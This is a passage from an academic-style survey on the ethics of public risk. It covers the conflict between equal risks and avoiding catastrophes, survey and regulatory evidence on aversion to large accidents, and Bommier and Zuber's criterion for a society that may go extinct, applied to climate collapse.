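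The obvious remedy is to penalize unequal risks separately, in addition to penalizing high death tolls. Keeney and Winkler did something like this in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), as did Sarin in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*. The planner then faces a trade-off and must decide how much extra spread in the death toll to accept for more equal risks.

How compatible the aims are also depends on what else we require of the planner. Fishburn studied this in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984) for a society of two people, which has four possible outcomes. He proposed six axioms about how to distribute a given expected toll over those outcomes, and looked for the largest sets of axioms that a planner can accept together. He did this first for planners who need only rank the prospects consistently, and then for planners whose ranking must also obey expected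 utility theory.

Ann and Bob's case shows why the second requirement is so restrictive. If the planner treats them alike, expected utility theory leaves only the value of *B* to decide. The planner needs *B* to be below 2 to favor equal risks when they are independent, but above 2 to disfavor a shared fate. Without expected utility theory, a planner could add the chance that both die to the gap between the two individual risks, and choose the prospect with the lowest total. A 20% risk for Ann alone scores 0.2, a shared risk of 10% scores 0.1, and independent risks of 10% score 0.01. This planner likes equal risks and, where risks are equal, dislikes a shared fate. The drawback, which the ex ante form of inequality aversion shares, is that the planner values a coin toss over who will bear the danger more than either of its possible results.

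A planner who knows everyone's risk and the probability of every death toll may still lack relevant information. Gajdos and colleagues describe a factory where different work rosters give each of five workers the same total risk of dying, and give the same 25% chance that exactly one worker dies. Under one roster, a single worker bears the whole risk of dying alone, while under another, two workers each bear half of it. A planner who cares how many others a person dies with may prefer one of these rosters. Surveys suggest that attitudes to such questions differ between cultures.

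### Equal risks with correlated deaths

Independence between deaths is a poor assumption for earthquakes, epidemics or industrial accidents. To drop this assumption, Bernard and colleagues start with two people whose deaths are independent, one facing a 50% risk and the other a 25% risk. A policy then equalises the risks at 37.5% each. The table shows four possible correlations between the two deaths after the policy, including one where they remain independent.

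| | Correlation | Neither dies | Exactly one dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 0 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Equal risks, never both | −0.6 | 25% | 75% | 0 |
| Equal risks, slight negative correlation | −0.07 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Equal risks, independent | 0 | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| Equal risks, always together | 1 | 62.5% | 0 | 37.5% |

Keeney's theorem covers only the fourth row. In the second row the policy makes the risks equal and the toll less catastrophic at the same time. The dividing line is the correlation at which the chance that both die is the same as before. If *ρ* is the correlation before the policy and *δ* the amount of risk that moves, this critical value is

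*ρ*\* = [*ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) − *δ*(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − *δ*)] / √((*p*₁ − *δ*)(1 − *p*₁ + *δ*)(*p*₂ + *δ*)(1 − *p*₂ − *δ*)).

The term subtracted in the numerator is the increase in the product of the two risks. In the example, *ρ* is 0 and the formula gives −1/15, or about −0.07. The policy makes the toll more catastrophic above that value and less catastrophic below it.

The conflict therefore persists whenever equalising the risks leaves the correlation between deaths unchanged or raises it. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which narrows the gap in risk between good and bad drivers. If a software fault could make every car crash on the same day, the system also makes their accidents more correlated. To serve both aims, a policy has to make deaths closer to mutually exclusive, which is impossible if they are already as close as the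 individual risks allow.

With three people, planners who all dislike catastrophes can disagree about the same policy. In another example from Bernard and colleagues, the three face risks of death of 75%, 25% and 50%, and a policy gives each of them a 50% risk. Without the policy, there is a 12.5% chance that all three die. With it, there is a 75% chance that exactly two die and a 25% chance that nobody does. No two people's deaths are correlated in either case, but the policy raises the variance of the death toll from 0.625 to 0.75 and eliminates the chance that all three die. A planner who measures how bad an outcome is by the square of the death toll gets an expected score of 2.875 without the policy and 3 with it, so opposes it. The planner who measures how good an outcome is by the square root of the fraction who survive gets 0.65 without the policy and 0.68 with it, so supports it.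 If a catastrophe means that everyone dies, the policy both equalizes risk and prevents catastrophe.

Bernard and colleagues find that, in a large population, one can't tell from individual risks alone whether some policies make a disaster more or less likely. Moving risk between two people can change the variance of their combined death toll by at most 2. But if the same policy also changes how everyone else's deaths are correlated, its effect on the variance of the total toll has no upper limit as the population grows.

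### Equal risks with unknown correlation

Often the planner doesn't know the correlation either. For the three buildings threatened by an earthquake, Blanchet and colleagues write full protection of two as (1, 1, 0) and equal protection of all three as (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), where each number is the probability that a building stays up. With equal protection, the chance that all three fall would be one in 27 if the collapses were independent, but it could be anything from zero to one in three, depending on how the collapses are correlated.

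Economists call this kind of ignorance ambiguity: the planner cannot assign a definite probability to each toll. Blanchet and colleagues measure it by the set of all probability distributions of the toll consistent with the individual risks. One policy is more ambiguous than another if its set contains everything in the other's set and more. They prove that in Keeney's model, one policy is more ambiguous than another exactly when it spreads risk more equally.

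Half of the proof uses a random draw. For any pattern of collapses possible under (1, 1, 0), a planner can assign the buildings' roles at random. Each building then stands with a probability of two-thirds, but the number that fall is the same as before. Equal risks therefore allow every toll distribution that unequal risks allow. They also allow patterns that unequal risks rule out, such as the collapse of all three.

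Whether this is good or bad depends on how much control the planner has. A planner who can choose the pattern can equalize risk without giving anything up, because using a lottery to decide who is exposed doesn't change the death toll. For Ann and Bob, if there is a 20% chance that one of them dies and a coin toss picks the victim, each faces a 10% risk and they never both die. But a planner who can't choose the pattern may face the worst one that the individual risks allow.

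The square-root planner illustrates the second situation. Bob's certain death is worth 0.71. Risks of 50% each are worth anything from 0.50 to 0.71 if the correlation is unknown, so at best they tie with Bob's certain death. Blanchet and colleagues consider planners who take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. They find that such a planner always favors equality only if the planner gives the worst case no weight or is risk prone about the death toll. If the square-root planner gives the worst case any weight, it chooses Bob's certain death over the equal risks.

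These results depend on strong assumptions. The planner knows each individual risk exactly but nothing about how the risks are related. Engineers may know that neighbouring buildings tend to collapse together, which would exclude the patterns that favor equality, so the conflict would remain. The planner also has a fixed amount of protection to distribute and cares only about how many are lost, and each unit of protection adds the same amount to a person's chance of survival. Blanchet and colleagues prove a weaker result for cases where returns increase, as when vaccination approaches the level that stops an epidemic. In those cases, for every distribution of losses possible under the unequal policy, the equal policy allows one that is at least as bad.

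Neither version covers diminishing returns, which are common when the cheapest precautions do the most good. Suppose a fully protected building is safe, a half-protected one has an 80% chance of standing, and an unprotected one is sure to fall. If a planner has enough protection to make one of two buildings safe, splitting it evenly between them cuts the expected number of collapses from 1 to 0.4. The planner may still not know whether the buildings would fall together, but even a cautious planner might accept that uncertainty for so large a reduction.

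### One cause that threatens everyone

In another example from Gajdos and colleagues, four passengers are on a sinking boat with a lifeboat built for two. They can draw lots for the two places, in which case exactly two people die, or all four can board, with a 50% chance that the lifeboat sinks and kills everyone. Each passenger's risk is 50% either way, so risk equity doesn't favor either option. A planner who avoids catastrophes chooses the lottery, one who values a common fate puts everyone in the lifeboat, and one who counts only expected deaths is indifferent. Gajdos and colleagues credit Fishburn with axioms that distinguish these three attitudes.

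A danger that will kill either everyone or no one exposes everyone equally, because they all die in the same states of the world. Among dangers with the same expected death toll, it also has the widest spread of possible tolls, so it is both perfectly equal and as catastrophic as possible. To make it less catastrophic without changing the expected toll, a planner has to arrange for some people to live when others die. The effect on equality depends on how the planner chooses the survivors.

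Suppose a single event has a 1% chance of killing all 1,000 members of a society. The planner could build a refuge for 100 of them, but the cost would leave less for prevention and raise the chance of the event to 1.11%. The expected number of deaths would still be ten. If the places go to officials, those 100 people face no risk and the other 900 face 1.11%, so the planner avoids the risk of losing everyone only by sharing risk unequally, which is Keeney's conflict. If the planner draws lots instead, the society still can't die out, and everyone's risk before the draw is 1%, because each person has a 90% chance of being left outside. After the draw, the risks are unequal, and the 100 people with places know that they are safe.

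But a lottery doesn't remove the objection from unanimity. If the refuge raised the chance of the event to 1.2%, each person's risk before the draw would be 1.08%, and people who cared only about their own survival would all vote against building it. The square-root planner would still build it, because it values the society at 0.992 with the refuge and 0.990 without it.

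## What surveys and safety rules show about aversion to large accidents

Keeney's theorem doesn't show whether people want deaths to count for more when they come together. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) reports a survey that put a version of this question to 118 people. They imagined a group of 100 people. Society could sacrifice one of them, whose identity nobody yet knew, or let each of the 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. The expected toll is one death either way, but with independent risks there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do. Of the 118 people surveyed, 100 approved of the sacrifice.

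Hammerton and colleagues concluded that, at least in choices of this kind, a majority of people are averse to catastrophe. But the independent risks carried little risk of catastrophe, since the chance of five or more deaths was only about 0.3%. The participants may simply have liked knowing the toll in advance. The result also failed to replicate. Rheinberger and Treich report that when Keller and Sarin repeated the study in 1988, 42 of their 53 participants preferred the independent risks. Support for the sacrifice had fallen from 85% to 21%, too large a drop to attribute to chance.

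### Most studies find catastrophe acceptance

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 results on hypothetical choices about other people's lives. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In one of the studies, from 1984, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have lowered the expected death toll by 10%.

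In 1995, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed. Rheinberger and Treich count another 67% as thinking the separate accidents worse, but someone who thought the two equally bad could also have disagreed. In a follow-up question that is easier to interpret, participants had to spend a fixed safety budget on preventing either large or small accidents, and 23% chose the large ones.

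People who manage public safety give different answers. In 1991, 22 senior French administrators stated what probability would make an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths as bad as a one-in-ten chance of an accident with ten. Someone who counted only expected deaths would say one in 100 and one in 1,000. The administrators' answers implied strong catastrophe aversion, perhaps because they were responsible for local safety. In a Swedish survey on traffic safety, members of the public preferred preventing frequent accidents with single deaths to preventing rare large ones. About 40% of public administrators agreed, but another 40% preferred to prevent the large accidents.

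The tally of 13 to three overstates the case for acceptance, because some of the studies barely test it. In one, Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders who each had a 15% chance of dying from a disease. A health officer could give everyone a small dose of serum, cutting each person's risk to 10%, or give larger doses to the 50 northerners, cutting their risk to 5% and leaving the southerners at 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich classify this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the death toll more variable, but the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 to 3.00 deaths. The participants also said which option was fairer, and their answers almost perfectly matched their choices, so fairness explains the result well enough without any attitude to large accidents.

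Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, designed a cleaner test. The captain of a ship in a storm finds 50 people awaiting rescue. One plan is sure to save exactly 45 of them, chosen by lottery, while the other has a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving none. Each person's chance of survival is 90% either way, so the plans differ only in whether the 50 people live or die together. In another version of the case, a bystander decides how to disperse toxic gas in a factory. Some participants got versions with a 10% chance instead of 90%. Yeo asked whether the decision-maker was morally required to choose the sure plan, required to gamble, or free to do either. The least popular answer in both the rescue and the gas cases was that the sure plan is required, which is the answer a catastrophe-averse planner would give. But opinions varied widely, and about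 half of the 400 people Yeo recruited failed an attention check, leaving 201 usable answers.

Experimenters can't test these attitudes with real deaths, but some have used money or points in a game. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students repeatedly chose a house in one of three villages. One village was safe. In another, disasters struck in one round out of 100 and hit 90% of the houses. In the last, they struck in one round out of ten and hit 9%. Any house in the two dangerous villages therefore had a 0.9% chance of damage in each round. The students chose these two villages about equally often (30% and 29% of choices when the safe village paid no better on average). After a disaster, however, they were more likely to move away if it had been one of the rare large ones. The experiments show that people can react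 more strongly to a large disaster after it happens without having tried harder to avoid it beforehand. But the students were protecting only their own points, so the results don't show how they would choose for others.

### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% of participants chose it, but only 22% chose it when it was described as leaving 400 to die.

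This reversal may have less to do with values than with how people read numbers. According to Yeo, Mandel thinks participants take "200 saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme is better than the gamble under the first description and worse under the second. The reversal disappeared when Mandel spelled out what would happen to everyone. In 2001 Druckman stated both how many would live and how many would die, and 43% chose the certain programme, so a modest majority gambled. Kjær and Nielsen (2016) found another effect of wording, with much stronger support for public safety measures when the description gave the number of deaths avoided than when it gave the equivalent reduction in risk.

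In the ship and disease cases, the certain option guarantees that somebody dies, while the gamble offers a chance of saving everyone. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people dislike choosing certain death for anyone. A person who gambles for this reason may still regard 600 deaths as a terrible disaster. That dislike can't explain the answers about the Underground, where both accident patterns kill the same number of people, and blame may matter more there. In a 2010 study of road accidents by Rheinberger, participants said that the authorities should be held accountable for repeated small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance.

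Another explanation is that people become less sensitive to each further death as the toll rises. Rheinberger estimated that his participants treated an accident with *d* deaths as about *d*^0.84 times as bad as a single death, so 100 deaths in one accident were about 48 times as bad as one. If people fail to register the difference between 100 deaths and 200, a planner has good reason to think their choices reflect a limitation of human feeling rather than a considered view about the value of lives.

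More recent experiments cast doubt on that explanation. *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* (2018) reports choices about rescues from fires, air crashes and accidents at sea. Participants tended to take risks, but they were no less willing to save one more life when more people were in danger. For most of them, each further death mattered more than the last. They gambled because they treated failure as less likely than the experimenters had told them. Suppose someone scores *d* deaths as *d*^1.2 and must choose between 50 certain deaths and a 50% chance of 100. The certain deaths score 109 and the gamble 126, so they should reject the gamble. If they treat the 50% chance as 40%, the gamble's score falls to 100 and they take it. Their optimism about the odds makes the choice look like catastrophe acceptance. A planner who shared their values and used the correct probability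 would avoid the gamble.

Aversion to catastrophe also depends on the type of danger. A study of electricity generation by Itaoka and colleagues found it for nuclear accidents, whereas Rheinberger found that people accepted catastrophe in road accidents. Rheinberger and Treich connect the difference with dread and with how much control people have over each danger. Huang, Chorus and van Cranenburgh similarly found that people weigh deaths caused by automated vehicles differently from deaths caused by conventional ones.

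Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, distinguishes an aversion to large numbers of deaths from an aversion to having a single event decide everyone's fate. People with the second aversion would rather "spin their own wheel", as drivers feel they do. Someone with only this aversion might object to a reactor but accept a motorway with the same distribution of deaths. Expected utility theory cannot represent this preference if outcomes consist only of death tolls, because it then ignores how the probabilities arise.

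Opposition to nuclear power may also reflect beliefs about how many people it will kill. In *Rating the Risks*, experts' judgements of the risk of various activities closely tracked annual deaths, while other people's judgements tracked them only moderately. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year. People who expect that many deaths can oppose reactors without giving extra weight to deaths that occur in the same accident.

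A large accident can also be evidence of further danger. Suppose residents are 90% confident in an official estimate that a plant has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year, but think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 5%. If an accident happens within a year, they should become about 85% confident in the higher figure, which raises their estimate of the annual risk from 0.6% to 4.3%. An ordinary car crash does not have this effect, because people already know roughly how often cars crash. Alarm after a disaster can therefore be reasonable even for someone who cares only about expected deaths. But this reason does not apply in surveys that fix the probabilities in advance, provided the participants believe them.

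### Rules that limit large accidents more strictly

In 1975, before most of these studies existed, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that the public seems to accept great harm from many small accidents more readily than lesser harm from rare severe ones (quoted in Rheinberger and Treich). Several regulators have since put this supposed aversion to severe accidents into their rules.

The usual tool is the frequency-number (FN) curve, which shows, for each number of deaths *d*, the expected frequency of accidents that kill at least *d* people. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal steps along them represent equal multiples. *Evaluating Technological Risk* (Lathrop 1981) describes the curve's use in a major American study of reactor safety. A regulator can draw a straight limit line on the same diagram and require a facility's whole curve to stay on or below it. At *d* deaths, the line's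 height is *C*/*d*^γ, where *C* sets how strict the limit is overall and γ sets how steeply it falls.

In this example, both lines allow accidents with at least ten deaths once in 1,000 years.

| Accidents that kill at least | Limit when γ = 1 | Limit when γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 100 people | once in 10,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 people | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |

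An accident with ten times the deaths may happen a tenth as often when γ is 1, but only a hundredth as often when γ is 2. Rheinberger and Treich interpret any value above 1 as catastrophe aversion, because it allows larger accidents to cause fewer expected deaths than smaller ones. At a facility whose curve follows the limit exactly, if γ is 1, accidents with 10 to 100 deaths cause about 0.023 deaths a year on average, and so do accidents with 100 to 1,000. If γ is 2, the figures are about 0.018 for the smaller accidents and 0.0018 for the larger ones.

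But even a line with γ equal to 1 can rule out the safer of two facilities. A gas depot whose only possible accident would kill 1,000 people, with an expected frequency of once in 80,000 years, would fail because the line allows such an accident only once in 100,000 years. A chemical works that could have accidents with exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths would pass if its curve touched the line at each of those tolls, although it would cause 0.028 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.0125 for the depot. This can happen because whether a facility passes depends only on the worst point on its curve. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits lack a sound theoretical basis. Regulators who use them typically discard the options that fail and apply cost-benefit analysis only to the rest, so they may discard a safer option before comparing expected deaths.

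Other proposed rules use the whole distribution of death tolls. One adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected toll and compares the result with a fixed threshold. If 1,000 people each face an independent 1% risk of death, the expected toll is ten, and the score with a multiple of three is about 19. A single event with a 1% chance of killing all 1,000 has the same expected toll but scores about 309.

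Regulators must also decide how strict the limits should be. As Linnerooth-Buyer describes, the British Health and Safety Executive suggested in 1987 that regulators could infer them from dangers people already seemed to accept. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below one in 1,000 a year, roughly the annual chance of an air crash in Britain killing 500 or more people. Industrial plants on Canvey Island had an estimated one-in-5,000 annual chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. From such figures the Executive concluded that the chance of a major accident should be below one in 1,000 a year and, if possible, below one in 5,000. However, people may live near a refinery because they can't afford to move or have never heard the estimate, so a danger's existence is weak evidence that they accept it.

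By 1993 the Netherlands had written aversion to large accidents into its legislation on industrial safety targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission at first set goals only for the risk to an individual living near a plant. After the Chernobyl accident, which caused few immediate deaths, the nuclear industry worried that a limit on individual risk alone would permit accidents too often. The Commission therefore added a guideline that large releases of radioactive material should happen no more than once in a million years. In 2016 Rheinberger and Treich reported that various European countries were using FN limits.

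Aversion can also enter through politics or the courts. Lathrop describes a proposed liquefied natural gas terminal at Oxnard, California. Consultants found the site very safe, but mentioned that an extraordinarily unlikely chain of events could kill up to 70,000 people. That number dominated the political debate, which ended in a requirement to build the terminal away from any city.

New York City banned large shipments of radioactive material by road in 1976, but a federal rule later overrode the ban. One study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause about 1,800 deaths, nearly all from later cancers, and had a probability of around one in a million, which gives about 0.002 expected deaths. The city sued over the rule, and a district judge ruled that some consequences are so grave that they matter however improbable. He also criticised the Department of Transportation for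 dismissing public concern. An appeals court reversed the decision and left the judgement to the department, which considered the public incapable of assessing such risks rationally.

### What a planner can learn from public attitudes

Linnerooth-Buyer sides with the public in this dispute. Cost-benefit analysts accept people's preferences about toothpaste and cars without checking whether buyers have judged the products correctly, and she sees no reason to treat preferences about risk differently. Experts have biases too, and people may understand the probabilities but be concerned about something else, such as whether they can trust the company running the plant.

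Opponents argue that money spent on preventing a dreaded accident could often save more lives elsewhere. Lichtenstein and colleagues think officials have a moral duty to save as many people as they can, even against public opinion. Linnerooth-Buyer replies that societies give up some life expectancy for other goods all the time, since almost any spending could have gone to saving lives. This shows that saving lives isn't the only legitimate aim of public spending, but not that a death in a large accident is worse than a death on the road.

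Which side is right in a particular case depends on why people hold the attitude. If people fear a plant because they overestimate the chance of an accident, a planner who adopts their estimate will put protection in the wrong place. If they have good reason to distrust its operators, the planner should revise the official estimate. Fear is itself a harm that the planner can count, but relieving it may take better information rather than a safer plant. None of these responses requires the planner to treat losing both Ann and Bob as more than twice as bad as losing one of them.

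An attitude is relevant to that score only if it expresses a judgement about what society ought to do, and most surveys don't ask for one. Linnerooth-Buyer gives the example of a man who kills every spider he finds but opposes eradicating them because he knows ecosystems need them. His behaviour shows that he dislikes spiders, but not which policy he thinks is right. Yeo similarly distinguishes feelings from moral judgements, since squeamishness may put people off an option they consider morally required.

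Yeo treats moral judgements about particular cases as evidence in ethics if they are reliable. One sign of unreliability would be verdicts that changed with the probabilities in a way people couldn't justify, and Yeo found no such change between the 90% and 10% versions of the cases. That is some reason to trust the judgements, but people who pass this test still disagree. A planner can't settle the disagreement by choosing the most popular answer, because the majority may be wrong.

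The surveys undermine the common argument that large accidents need stricter limits because the public demands them. They are much less useful for judging dangers to a whole society, because it is consistent to gamble on saving all 50 people on the island but refuse the same gamble if those 50 are the last people alive.

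## Bommier and Zuber's criterion for a society that may end

Someone who refuses to gamble with the last 50 people alive is probably thinking of the generations who could follow. Keeney's planner can't consider those generations, because a death toll excludes people who are never born. In 2008, the economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber derived a criterion that includes future generations. It treats all generations alike and allows the planner to be averse to catastrophe, neutral towards it or accepting of it.

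In Bommier and Zuber's model, generations live one after another and nobody knows which will be the last. Generation *t* has utility *u*ₜ if it exists, and a generation that never exists has a utility of zero. A history of humanity is a list of utilities that ends at extinction, and extinction does harm by shortening this list. A prospect assigns a probability to each possible history.

### Three axioms

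Bommier and Zuber's planner follows expected utility theory, as Harsanyi's does, but they replace ex ante Pareto with a weaker principle that applies only when the generations' risks are independent. The principle doesn't apply to either of the two coin tosses in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, so the planner can prefer one of them. It also doesn't apply to extinction, because a generation can exist only if the previous one did, so their chances of existing are correlated.

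The next axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, requires that how well past generations lived should not affect the planner's choice between policies, since no policy can change it. Some familiar criteria violate this, including judging a history by its average well-being. Suppose ten people are alive with a utility of 7 each, and another 100 will live with 5 each if humanity avoids extinction. The additional people would lower the average from 7 to 5.2, so a planner using this criterion has no reason to prevent extinction. If the planner also counts 1,000 past people with 3 each, the same future raises the average from 3.04 to 3.22, and extinction becomes bad. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) analyses reversals of this kind.

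Finally, the planner must treat generations equally, so swapping two generations' utilities makes a history neither better nor worse. This rules out pure time preference, the common practice of giving people's utility less weight merely because they live later.

### From the axioms to a product

Suppose there are only two generations, with utilities *a* and *b*. Hold the second at *b* for certain and let the first face a gamble that averages *a*. A certain utility is independent of everything, so the weaker Pareto principle applies, and the gamble must be exactly as good as *a* for certain. That can hold for every gamble only if the planner's value rises in a straight line with *a*. The same argument applies to *b*. The value can therefore contain only a constant, multiples of *a* and *b*, and a multiple of *ab*. Equal treatment gives *a* and *b* the same weight, so on a suitable scale

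*U* = *a* + *b* − *εab*,

where *ε* is a number that the planner chooses. Full ex ante Pareto would force it to be zero.

A third generation with utility *c* brings in one new unknown, *κ*:

*U* = *a* + *b* + *c* − *ε*(*ab* + *ac* + *bc*) + *κabc*.

If the first generation is already dead, the part that still depends on the planner's choice is

(1 − *εa*)(*b* + *c*) − (*ε* − *κa*)*bc*.

The dead generation's utility must not affect how the planner ranks prospects for the other two. The second coefficient therefore has to be *ε* times the first whatever *a* is, which requires *κ* = *ε*². The same reasoning fixes the new term for each further generation, and for *n* generations the expression simplifies to

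*U* = (1/*ε*)[1 − (1 − *εu*₁)(1 − *εu*₂) … (1 − *εu*ₙ)].

As *ε* approaches zero, this becomes the plain sum *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) starts from a different family of criteria and also finds that independence of the utilities of the dead leaves only the utilitarian form and a special multiplicative one.

The formula makes sense only while *ε* times every generation's utility is below 1. If one generation exceeds that limit, its factor turns negative, and making another generation happier would lower the history's value.

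### What the sign of *ε* means

If every generation has the same utility *u*, the first adds *u* to the value of history, and each later one adds 1 − *εu* times as much as the one before. The quantity *εu* therefore measures catastrophe avoidance independently of the units of utility. When *εu* is 0.01, 100 certain generations are worth 0.63/*ε*, while a coin toss between no generations and 200 is worth 0.43/*ε*, although the expected number of generations is the same. The planner would accept as few as 57 certain generations to avoid the gamble.

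The table gives the values as multiples of *u* for three planners.

| *εu* | 100 generations for certain | Even chance of 0 or 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63 | 43 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| −0.01 | 170 | 316 |

The formula also applies to Ann and Bob, if dying counts as never having existed and survival is worth 1. Both surviving is worth 2 − *ε*, one surviving is worth 1, and neither surviving is worth 0. When *ε* is 0.5, the fixed, independent and shared patterns are worth 1, 0.875 and 0.75. Losing one person lowers the value by 0.5 and losing both lowers it by 1.5, so this *ε* matches the planner who scored the loss of both as three times as bad as the loss of one. The planner who scored the loss of both as 1.5 times as bad has an *ε* of −1.

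Keeney's conflict between catastrophe avoidance and risk equity also arises here. If Ann and Bob survive independently with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, the value is *q*₁ + *q*₂ − *εq*₁*q*₂. Equalising the probabilities while keeping their sum fixed again raises their product, which lowers the value if *ε* is positive and raises it if *ε* is negative. A planner therefore avoids catastrophe if *ε* is positive and favours risk equity if it is negative, and the axioms permit either sign.

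### Why a planner who dreads extinction discounts the future

A discount rate measures how quickly the planner's weight on a small benefit falls as the benefit moves to later generations. Suppose every generation has utility *u* and each has a probability *p* of being the last. If *V* is the expected value of a history from its first generation onwards, then

*V* = *u* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *εu*)*V*.

The weight on a small benefit shrinks by the same factor, (1 − *p*)(1 − *εu*), with each generation, so the discount rate is

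*ρ* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*εu*.

If *p* is 0.1% and *εu* is 2%, *ρ* is about 2.1%. If the people born each year count as a generation, a benefit 100 years away gets 12% of the weight of the same benefit today. If the planner allowed only for the chance of extinction, the future benefit would get 90%.

As *p* falls towards zero, *ρ* falls only to *εu*, so this planner still discounts the future by 2% a year even when extinction is almost impossible. This seems to conflict with equal treatment, because if the planner knew that exactly 500 generations would live equally well, they would give a benefit the same weight whichever generation received it.

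The planner discounts later generations because history may be short. Within any one history every generation gets the same weight, but that weight is multiplied by 0.98 for each extra generation the history contains. Later generations exist only in long histories, where each generation gets less weight, while early ones exist in short histories too. With *p* at 0.1%, histories that end within 100 generations have a combined probability of about 9.5% but account for 88% of the weight on a benefit to the first generation. If extinction becomes less likely, all the weights fall, but the ratio between one generation's weight and the next's hardly changes.

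A planner who is averse to an early end to humanity gives less weight to the people who would live if the end came late. A negative *ε* has the opposite effect. With *p* at 0.1%, the discount rate is negative once *εu* is below about −0.1%. If the rate is negative and humanity could last indefinitely, the future has infinite expected value, and extinction is infinitely bad even though no generation's utility is large. *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* warns that applying results from social choice theory to catastrophes can have this consequence even when each individual's utility is bounded.

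A planner who uses the plain sum also discounts the future when extinction is possible. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models the discount rate for a whole population as the extinction risk plus the individual death rate, minus the birth rate. When the population is constant, this equals the extinction risk. The paradox in the title is that a higher extinction risk gives the planner less reason to prevent a particular disaster now. Surviving the next period leads to about 1,000 more generations on average if each has a 0.1% chance of being the last, but only about 100 if the chance is 1%. The planner therefore has a tenth as much reason to prevent the disaster in the second case.

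### A ceiling on the value of the future

The combined value of good generations can't exceed 1/*ε*, however many there are. When *εu* is 0.01, that limit is 100 times the value of a single generation existing alone, and the first 500 generations reach 99.3% of it. The planner therefore prefers 500 generations for certain to a gamble with a 99% chance that humanity lasts forever and a 1% chance that it never exists. This should trouble anyone drawn to the criterion because extinction would destroy a vast future, since the planner gives hardly any value to the generations after the first 500.

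Independence of the utilities of the dead limits this result. After 500 generations have lived, the planner can disregard them and will care about the next few as much as an earlier planner cared about the first few. The distant future gets little weight only when a choice also affects people who live before it.

But the same axiom makes the planner's aversion hard to justify at the end of history. Fleurbaey suspects that the aversion depends on the danger to later generations. To test this, suppose humanity is sure to survive until some date and could then have at most two more generations. Under one policy, the first of these is certain to exist and the second never will. Under the other, there is a 50% chance that both exist and a 50% chance that neither does. The expected number of extra generations is one under each policy, and nobody could live after these two generations.

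A planner with a positive *ε* chooses the first policy. If the generation that is certain to live adds one unit of value, the coin toss adds 1 − *εu*/2, or 0.995 when *εu* is 0.01. The difference is small, but the planner denies the last generation any chance of existing in order to avoid a shared fate. No later generations exist under either policy, so effects on them can't explain the choice.

The ceiling doesn't apply to harm. Lives worse than never existing have negative utility, and each further generation of them adds more harm than the one before. With *εu* at 0.01 for good generations and −0.01 for bad ones, 200 good generations are worth 0.87/*ε* and 200 bad ones −6.3/*ε*. The planner would allow a 200-generation history to begin only if the chance that it would be bad were below about 12%. A planner who uses the plain sum would accept any chance below 50%.

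*Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* (2022) proposes that when it is uncertain who will exist, the better life should go to the person who is more likely to exist. Given some basic axioms, this principle is equivalent to an additive criterion. Bommier and Zuber's planner can violate it. Suppose Ann has a 50% chance of existing, in a history with 100 other generations, and Bob has a 40% chance of existing alone. If *εu* is 0.01, a small benefit has a weight of about 0.18 if it goes to Ann and 0.4 if it goes to Bob, so the planner would give Bob the better life.

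In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) derive the plain expected sum from dominance principles for society and for individuals, together with other axioms. A planner who maximises the expected value of the product respects dominance for society, since a history that is better in every state has a higher expected value. That planner must therefore reject dominance for individuals or one of the other axioms. Zuber helped derive both criteria, and the choice between them depends on which premises one finds harder to give up.

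### An application to climate collapse

In *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013) tested how much the criterion changes advice about climate policy. In their model, society can consume its output, invest it, or give up some of it to use cleaner technology. Greenhouse gases do harm only by raising the annual chance of an irreversible collapse. After a collapse, welfare no longer depends on what people did before it.

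In the main simulations, collapse means an 85% fall in annual consumption, from about $6,500 per person to about $1,000, rather than extinction. The planner assigns zero utility to that lower level. The annual chance of a collapse unrelated to pollution is one in 100,000. If greenhouse gases reach three times their pre-industrial level, pollution adds 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of collapse in the lower-risk case and 1 percentage point in the higher-risk case.

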